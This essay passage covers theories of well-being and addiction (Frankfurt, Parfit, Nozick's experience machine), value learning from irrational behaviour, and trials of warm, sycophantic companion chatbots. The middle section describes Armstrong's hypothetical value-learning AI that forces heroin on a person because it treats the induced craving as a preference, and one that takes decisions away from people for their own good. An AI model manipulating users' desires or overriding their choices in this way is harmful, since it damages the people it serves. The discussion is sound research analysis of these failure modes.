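It is less clear that a second-order desire should always take priority, since a drug or an electrode could produce one just as it produces a craving. The Dutchman whose stimulator made him love Johnny Cash fully endorsed his new taste. If heroin made its users glad to crave it, they would all be willing addicts by Frankfurt's test. The test works best for unwilling addicts, because their objection to the craving is unlikely to come from the craving itself.

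### Parfit's drug and 14,600 satisfied desires

While Frankfurt was writing about freedom, the philosopher Derek Parfit used a different addict to ask what makes a life good for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes an offer to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day will go on as it does now.

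Most people would refuse. According to Parfit, though, some theories of well-being imply that they would be turning down a benefit. These theories, which he calls "summative", measure how well a life goes by adding up its satisfied and frustrated desires. Each satisfied desire adds to the total and each frustrated desire subtracts from it, in proportion to its strength.

Suppose you live with the drug for 40 years. Ignoring leap days, that is 40 × 365 = 14,600 mornings, with one strong desire on each, and you satisfy all of them. Parfit gives no figures for the strength of the desires, so let each morning's desire count for 10 points. Let your original wish not to become addicted count for 50, and let your wish to be free of the addiction count for 3 on every day that it goes unfulfilled. The total is then

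14,600 × (10 − 3) − 50 = 102,150.

The drug has made your life better by 102,150 points, though it gave you no additional pleasure on any of those days. The total becomes positive on the eighth morning. Changing the numbers doesn't help much, because a long enough addiction will always count as a gain if the daily desire is stronger than the daily regret.

Parfit shows that we can't solve this problem by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have, though Frankfurt's unwilling addict would ask for something close to that. A person in great pain intensely wants the pain to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If unwanted desires don't count, it can't be bad for this person to be in agony.

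Parfit's solution is to count only "global" preferences, those about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and if you became addicted you would still prefer to be cured. The 14,600 morning desires are "local", and he leaves them out because you already considered them in forming the global preference. He supports this with a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life in which each day contains a few small pleasures and is barely worth living. Adding up the days favours the second life if it is long enough. Parfit thinks he would probably prefer the first, whichever life he actually had.

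This handles the drug well because the global preference is the same before and after the injection. Parfit specifies that the person has this preference whichever way their life actually goes. The willing addict is a harder case because he may prefer a life without heroin before he starts and a life with it once he is addicted. For cases where people would be glad of whichever option they chose, Parfit suggests comparing how glad they would be. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, then staying at home gives you the better evening. By that rule, a life of addiction would be better if heroin made people glad enough to be addicted.

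Observers also have to find out what a person's global preference is, because they can't infer it from what the person does each morning, when the local desire is strongest.

### Why behaviour can't separate a preference from a bias

Machine-learning researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers the reward function they are trying to maximise. Most methods assume that people choose the best option or make only random mistakes. An addict's mistakes, if they are mistakes, are systematic and recur in the same situations, such as at a particular street corner.

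Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a system could work out a person's values and irrationality at the same time. They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which assigns values to actions in different situations, and a "planner" *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is a policy, π. An explanation of the person is any pair of planner and reward function that produces this policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

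For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Imagine a man who takes heroin whenever he passes the corner where he used to buy it, and never anywhere else. If not taking heroin has a value of 0, all of these explanations fit:

| Value of heroin at the corner | Value of heroin elsewhere | How he decides |
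|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | He picks the option with the highest value |
| −1 | −1 | At the corner he adds 2 to heroin, then picks the highest |
| −1 | +1 | He picks the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | He follows a fixed rule and values nothing |

The first row describes a rational man who likes heroin in one place. The second describes an addict who never values heroin but feels a pull of 2 when he meets the cue. His total is then −1 + 2 = 1, which is more than 0, so he takes it. Most people would find the second row believable and the last two absurd. But all four predict the same behaviour at the corner and everywhere else, so watching him for longer would not show which row is right.

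Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of values and planner. A program that describes the man's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce the first, third and fourth rows, so these explanations are always close to the simplest possible. The program for the second row must also specify the bias, including its strength and where it applies. Reversing both the values and the planner, as between the first row and the third, adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

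The theorem assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the believable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the believable explanation of a real person is more complex than the trivial ones. They point out that biases are numerous and hard to measure, and that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

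If the man tells the system that he wants to quit, his statement is also behaviour, and the same four kinds of explanation apply to it. He might be reporting his values, or saying what his family wants to hear. To give his words more weight than his drug purchases, the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about values or rationality that no observation can supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and often make the same ones, which is why they can agree that a friend is drinking against his own wishes.

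Evidence about what happens inside a person might help identify what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal her motive. She wants the money if she stays in because she has calculated from the cards that she will probably win, and she wants to flatter Bob if she stays in because his confidence suggests that she will lose. Research on "wanting" and liking could similarly show that a cue caused a burst of dopamine just before the addict bought heroin. It would still take a normative assumption to conclude that a desire with that cause doesn't count as one of his values.

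### An AI that creates the demand it satisfies

A value learner that makes the wrong assumption could do more harm than misreading an addict's preferences. In *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, Armstrong describes an AI that can either force heroin on a person or not. The person has five possible responses, from strongly seeking more heroin to strongly avoiding it. They will desperately seek more if the AI forces heroin on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

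The AI assumes that the person is rational and that their preferences are a fixed fact about them. At first it knows little about people, but its designers have given it the vague idea that heroin is bad. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to a strong dislike of heroin, which gives forced heroin a value of −2, and 0.45 to a mild dislike, which gives it −1. Even if it assigns the remaining 0.1 to a strong liking, worth +2, the expected value of forcing heroin is

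0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

Leaving the person alone reverses each sign and has an expected value of +1.15, so the AI leaves them alone.

Then the AI learns exactly how people behave, including that this person would desperately seek heroin after a forced dose and avoid it without one. A rational person would do both only if they strongly preferred heroin when the AI forces it on them and mildly preferred to avoid it otherwise. Forcing heroin satisfies the strong preference and is worth 2, while leaving the person alone satisfies the mild one and is worth 1, so the AI forces the heroin.

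The AI's predictions were correct, but once it had learned enough to predict the craving, it treated the craving as a preference. If it had assumed instead that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever their values, it would not have counted the craving as evidence of what the person wanted, and it could have relied on their behaviour without the drug. But the AI can't learn from observation which assumption is right, since both lead to the same predictions about behaviour.

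Readers raised several objections. One imagined a drug that only cures its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. It would be rational to avoid this drug at first and seek it once addicted, so the change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that heroin has overridden anything. Another, commenting on *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, asked why the AI should treat the craving as evidence that heroin is good for the addict, when it could equally be evidence that going without is bad. On that reading, forcing heroin on someone creates a need and no benefit, much like Parfit's injections. A further comment replaced the heroin with a single sock, which makes the person want another. Hardly anyone would object to this, although the structure is the same, so whatever makes the heroin case wrong must come from assumptions about heroin and people that the model leaves out.

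Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that an AI may act on a craving even when it is nearly certain that the craving isn't a real preference, if satisfying it would score highly enough. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 1, and the AI is 99% sure that heroin is bad for them, with a value of −1. Forcing heroin on them still has the higher expected value if there is a 1% chance that it satisfies a preference worth more than 199, because 0.01 × 199 − 0.99 = 1. The AI can also choose which craving to create, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

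An AI that gets the person's values right can also be dangerous. If it correctly concludes that the man at the corner wants to stay off heroin, it will expect him to fail, and it can serve his values better by taking the decision away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this applies to anyone who isn't fully rational, and that their model doesn't yet include self-determination, which would give the AI a reason to let people decide for themselves.

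## Companion chatbots: growing attachment and fading enjoyment

The AI that forces heroin on people is hypothetical, but real chatbots can also influence what their users want, especially when they act as a friend or partner. Services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have attracted hundreds of millions of users in total, and many people turn to general-purpose assistants for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and about 4% did so every day.

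The team then had these people talk to a chatbot for a month. They wanted to know whether a warmer chatbot would make people enjoy it less but "want" it more, as sometimes happens with addictive drugs.

### How the researchers set the dose of warmth

Every participant talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers changed its manner with a steering vector. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one of these layers. The team trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. They adjusted it until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely.

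Steering replaces the model's activations *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At 1 it jokes, talks about its feelings, claims experiences it never had and expresses interest in getting to know the user. At −1 it is formal and distant. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as the dose increased, and no less coherent.

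Instructing the model to be friendly or reserved would have been easier, but users can undo an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones moved by less than 0.25.

Warmer settings of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with its user or flatter them, so participants may have been reacting partly to flattery.

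### Four weeks of conversations

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 people to one of the five settings. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations (memory made little difference). Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. About nine in ten stayed to the end. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and completed a follow-up survey about a month later.

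The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the month-long trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warm models compared with cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher after the first session | The lead fell to 4 points by the 20th session |
| How helpful it was | No difference | Stable |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points more positive | The benefit shrank |
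| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warm models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Compared after adjusting for answers at the start |
| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference at the end | Compared after adjusting for scores at the start |

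The gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold models closed as ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the warm models lost about 3 points and the cold ones gained nearly 4. So people tired of the warm models only a little, and slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold ones.

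Kirk and colleagues treat these ratings as "liking", but a person who scores the model after a conversation is, strictly speaking, expressing approval. Mood is closer to pleasure, and people who discussed emotional topics recorded theirs just before and just after each conversation. As with the ratings, the lift in mood was larger for the warm models and faded over the weeks.

The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated difference between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a sizeable benefit from the warm models is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics for the month ended with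 slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

People's engagement, attachment and wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower with the warmest model, at a dose of 1. The researchers compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

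Averages can hide people who move in opposite directions, so the researchers also fitted two trend lines for each participant. One line followed how likeable and engaging the person found the model, and the other followed their sadness at parting. Sorting people by whether each line went up or down gave four profiles:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
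| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and sadness rose or fell together. Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of "dependency formation".

They express how much the chatbot contributed to this as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. It was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, and also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. Having both is the closest to how people use companion apps.

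A number needed to harm of 23 means a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio, it implies that roughly 21% of people with cold models and 25% of people with warm ones fitted the dependency profile. With warmth and emotional topics combined, the rates were about 18% and 27%. Most people who fitted the profile would therefore probably have fitted it whichever model they had.

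People also fit the profile easily, because it depends only on the direction of the two lines. Someone whose liking slipped by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who can't stop thinking about the chatbot. The statistical evidence for the effect of warmth alone is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got *p* = 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cut-off. The evidence for the combined effect is much stronger, at *p* = 0.002.

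### Is sadness at parting a kind of "wanting"?

The case for a split between liking and "wanting" depends heavily on participants' sadness, which the researchers measured with a single statement, that the person felt sad the week's conversations were finished. This is a loose measure of "wanting", because people can "want" something without noticing it, as Fischman and Foltin's cocaine users seem to have done, and they would then report no sadness at losing it. People are also often sad at the end of a holiday without feeling any urge to book another. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so it may reflect the ending more than a month of growing attachment.

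Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses, so their attendance reveals very little about what they wanted. It would be more telling to see whether people came back without pay. At the end of the study, though, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. In all, 44% said goodbye, but people with warm models were not significantly more likely to do so, on average, than people with cold ones. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so something else about the groups could explain the difference.

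Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that early excitement also wears off in a good friendship or marriage while the attachment deepens, so fading novelty is not a bad sign in itself. But they argue that a deepening friendship should also bring more mutual understanding, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. This is a reasonable reply, but it applies to the cold models as well. The feeling of being understood declined only slightly faster among people with warm models than among those with cold ones, and people with warm models still felt much more understood at the end.

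The wish for future companionship is better evidence that the warm models changed what people wanted, because the result comes from the randomised comparison and takes account of what people said at the start, and because a single conversation with a warm model in the second trial had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. This doesn't show that these people had become dependent, since some may have tried an AI companion for the first time and found that it suited them.

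It is also hard to tell how the month affected people's health compared with having no chatbot, since everyone in the main trial had one. The researchers again had to use the people who had only one conversation as the comparison group. People who discussed politics every day ended the month in slightly better emotional health than that group, and people who discussed their feelings ended it in about the same health. Kirk and colleagues think that emotional conversations with an AI may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, though this too relies on comparing groups that were not randomised.

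### What other trials found

Several other teams have run randomised trials, and few found that companion chatbots do much good or harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, whether the chatbot's voice was neutral or engaging, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

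According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), which reanalysed that trial's data, participants initially preferred humans to AI for emotional support, but their preferences had shifted towards AI after a month. This resembles the increased wish for companionship in the UK trial. Without a group that did not use a chatbot, though, it is difficult to know how much of the shift the conversations caused.

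Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive by nature. It is also a measure of what people did after the study, which the UK trial lacks.

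Some results favour the chatbots more clearly. *CoMPASS* (2026), which is mostly about the risks of attachment to AI, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites a study in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of those users are right, that benefit would outweigh a great deal of mild sadness at parting. An average over a general population could easily miss it.

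A University of British Columbia trial that compared a chatbot with human contact got a different result. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in the journal. But only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and they were also the most likely to continue after the study ended. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of opportunities to meet people, and that a chatbot might help someone isolated more, such as an elderly person.

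Longer-term evidence is less favourable, but also less certain. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. The study was observational and almost two thirds of the users did not return, so the researchers had to rely on statistical corrections.

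Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues for help again. The loss of human contact may therefore have little to do with how warm a chatbot is.

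People may also prefer a chatbot that makes their other relationships less satisfying. In a three-week experiment, people who used a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social lives (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). When the researchers let people choose between response styles, a majority still picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

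### Why first impressions mislead

Developers typically train chatbots on preferences that people express after a single interaction. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences systematically overestimate how much people will approve of a warm, relationship-seeking manner in the long run. After one session, their warm models led by 11 points on engagement, almost three times the lead at the end of the month.

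Commercial models may already reflect this. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the team's own model at a dose of 0.3, not far from the 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

Collecting the ratings later would help but would not solve the problem. After 20 sessions, people still found the warm models 4 points more engaging, even though those models were no more helpful and had not measurably improved people's health. A developer who waited the full month and then followed the engagement ratings would still have chosen the warm models.

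## The experience machine: a life people would enjoy and say they would refuse

With electrodes, drugs and chatbots, it was often unclear how much people enjoyed what they chose, and some of the enjoyment faded. The American philosopher Robert Nozick removed that uncertainty by imagining a machine that supplies any experience a person wants. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he thought that people would still refuse to spend their lives in it, and concluded that something matters to them besides how life feels.

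### The machine and its rules

Someone in the machine floats in a tank with electrodes on their brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that the person feels as if they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, and believes it is really happening. People choose their experiences from a large library of other lives. Every two years they come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose their experiences for the next two years.

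Nozick tries to exclude reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with the value of experience. Nobody has to stay outside for the sake of others, because they can plug in too, and readers should ignore who would service the machines. A few moments of distress before plugging in shouldn't count for much against a lifetime of bliss. In 1989, he returned to the idea and made the choice one for the rest of life, with machines run by friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy. Users would forget that they had plugged in, and anyone who would miss uncertainty could add a random element. He also told readers not to compare the machine with a life of torture, because he wanted to know whether a life inside would be the best life there is.

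Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. The first is that people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. The second is that people want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". The third is that the machine confines people to a world that other people made up, while many want contact with something deeper. He thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

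Nozick then imagines further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked. A transformation machine turns you into any sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain yourself. That deals with the second reason, but Nozick is sure that nobody would use it to become brave and kind and then climb into the tank. A result machine produces any effect on the world that you would have produced, which satisfies the wish to make a difference. He is disturbed that all of these machines live our lives for us. Perhaps, he suggests, people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, and no machine can do that for them.

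### Before, during and between programmes

Nozick's rules put the three signals in conflict, and the conflict changes over time:

| When | Pleasure | Approval | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entering | That of an ordinary life | Most people disapprove of the machine | Most say they would stay out |
| Inside | Whatever the person ordered | Sincere, but for a novel or friendship that doesn't exist | Presumably still for the real thing, which they think they have |
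| During a break (1974 version) | Possibly some distress | A verdict on the past two years by someone who knows where they were | Nozick takes it for granted that they go back |

A person in the machine may still care about reality. If asked whether they would rather have a real friend or a simulated one, they would probably say a real one, as they would have before they entered, but they would wrongly believe that their simulated friends were real. Heroin gives people a new craving, whereas the machine can change their beliefs without changing their preferences.

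Nozick's 1989 version includes a more ordinary example. A man is proud of his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner is unfaithful, his children detest him, and he never finds out. He takes pleasure in his success and his family because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real. If he rated his life highly, he would be basing that rating on false beliefs about it.

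The breaks are the only time when users know both what the machine feels like and that their experiences came from a machine, so their verdict then is the best informed of the three. But after ten years of two-year programmes, they may have little left outside to go back to.

### The argument against hedonism

Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. For decades many philosophers thought he had refuted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several experiments on the machine, listed 28 scholars who wrote that the objection succeeds.

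Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they cautiously call the best version of the argument. Slightly condensed, it has five premises:

1. Experiences in the machine are much better than those in real life.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to these people in itself.
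4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The fifth premise is a definition. The first is a stipulation, but readers have to be able to accept it, and some philosophers can't. Bramble objected in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to provide the pleasures of love and friendship, but this changes the example, since Nozick says that the machine provides them. Belshaw has a better objection. An unremarkable person who suddenly ran up mountains and wrote like Proust would find this odd, so the machine would have to alter their mind a great deal to keep them convinced, perhaps so much that they would no longer be the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy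 replies that the person's survival is implicitly part of the thought experiment, but Belshaw's point is that Nozick may be unable to guarantee both survival and such spectacular experiences. The problem seems smaller if the experiences are less spectacular.

The fourth premise moves from what people value to what is good for them. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. Weijers and Nicholls accept that people can care about the wrong things, but they point out that ethicists have to rely on intuitions about value at some stage. Nozick thought that people want reality because it is good for them, rather than that their wanting it makes it good, much as objective-list theories of well-being treat friendship or knowledge.

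### Could the wish for reality come from pleasure?

Matthew Silverstein disputed this step in 2000, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem unrelated to it. A child might learn that real friends and real achievements tend to feel good, come to want them for their own sake, and go on wanting them as an adult even when a machine could provide the same feelings. The adult's refusal would then come from the pursuit of pleasure, and a hedonist could explain it without admitting that reality has value of its own.

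The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who refuse the machine are knowingly choosing less pleasure, so anyone who claims they are really pursuing pleasure has to appeal to unconscious desires. This doesn't quite answer Silverstein, because a desire that grew out of pleasure can later conflict with it. Research on addiction is a bigger problem for him. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the brain's "wanting" system can make people want things without much help from pleasure, so pleasure doesn't shape every desire. Even where it does, the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Children, for example, learn correct arithmetic partly because adults praise them for it.

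A weaker version of the idea is easier to believe: the thought of climbing into a tank for life is unpleasant now, which may put people off whatever they think about the value of reality. Similarly, some people don't go to the dentist although they know they would benefit, and some would love to see another continent but won't board a plane. Nozick told his readers to disregard their distress about entering the tank, but they may not be able to.

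### How many people refuse, and why

The second and third premises are claims about real people, so researchers can test them. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, 13% would enter or leaned towards it, and 10% gave another answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that they should perhaps have asked whether it is rational to enter, and say they left the details to the reader. A philosopher who wanted to enter but had two small children to care for could truthfully answer no.

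Students gave similar answers. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Asked why, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others, and 9% thought coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to an overactive imagination, because these students called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair to those who said "unnatural", since Nozick himself objects to living in an artificial world.

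Training in philosophy doesn't make people's answers much more reliable. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) compared philosophers with lay people on several versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people ignored or embellished part of the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One philosopher, for example, explained that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the lay people's. Löhr also notes that in earlier experiments, some people who refused the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

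Whether people accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is produced. In a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, 29% accepted a place in an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would make them feel just as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two offers are not comparable, because people who take the pill still perceive the world as it is. They keep their real friends and lose only the feelings that fit their circumstances. But Nozick would expect more people to accept an offer that leaves them in contact with reality, so the difference could support his view. It could also arise because pills are more familiar than the machine, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

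### Telling people that they are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, then people who learn they are already in one should want to leave. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tested it in a paper published in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

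De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% preferred to stay. When De Brigard told students only that their real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% did.

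De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He thinks people don't want to abandon the life they know, whether it is real or simulated. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) and adds that risk aversion may also influence people's answers.

The prison result isn't very informative, because people who care about reality may care more about staying out of prison. The Monaco result is more striking, but it comes from 12 of only 24 students, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original story to comparable students, so there is no baseline. His own story still allows the status quo to influence the answers, because staying in the machine is now the default.

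Basil Smith pointed out that unplugging would also mean losing everyone you know. In 2011 he tested a similar story on people from two countries and various backgrounds, stressing that they would have to start life anew, and 71% stayed in the machine. They were not obviously being irrational. Someone who won't give up a familiar life and family for a villa in Monaco may simply love them, which doesn't sound much like hedonism. If attachment to one's present life explains the refusals, that undermines Nozick's third premise but does little to support hedonism.

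### What would be best for Boris?

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Of roughly 80 students, 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

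Weijers also tested versions that fell between Nozick's and this one. The middle two figures below follow from the differences he gives in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018):

| Version | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 16% |
| A rewritten offer with fewer distractions | about 32% |
| The same offer, made to a stranger | about 44% |
| A stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 55% |

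Only the last step targets status quo bias alone, and it accounts for about 12 of the 40 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, since people are less attached to someone else's life. Rewriting the offer produced the largest single change.

Rowland points out that the majority who chose the machine need not be hedonists. Boris would enjoy life far more inside it, so a student who valued both pleasure and reality could choose it for the extra pleasure. But the other 45% chose reality even though Boris would enjoy it much less, which is hard to explain if they thought that only pleasure was good for him. Weijers himself concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

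Weijers later surveyed American adults recruited online instead of students. He asked 140 of them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine with no illness or disability, where they would meet "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept. In a second survey, he asked 101 people to imagine that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept. In both surveys, he asked people to ignore the effects on family and friends and consider only what was best for themselves.

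Weijers estimates that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. Part of this effect reflects a real difference in what people are choosing between, rather than a distortion. The machine in the second survey offers only imitations of a person's family, but by then the family is no longer there in reality either. Much of what people want from reality may therefore be the particular people in it. Nozick thought so too. He wrote in 1989 that we want a reality we share with others, and he found it distressing that each person in the machine would be alone in an illusion.

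People who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the first of these offers. Weijers admits that he tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, but the link with depression makes sense, because someone whose life feels bad gives up less by leaving it for the machine.

### Two lives that feel the same

In nearly all of these experiments, people had to weigh reality against pleasure. In *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), the philosopher Eden Lin instead compares two lives that feel exactly alike from beginning to end, one in reality and one in a machine. Both contain the same amount of pleasure, so a hedonist has to count them as equally good. If the real life is better for the person who lives it, hedonism is false. Neither person moves from one life to the other, so status quo bias can't affect the comparison.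 Lin claims only that this gives us some reason to reject hedonism. Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, had already described such a pair. One person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, and the other only has the experience of doing so.

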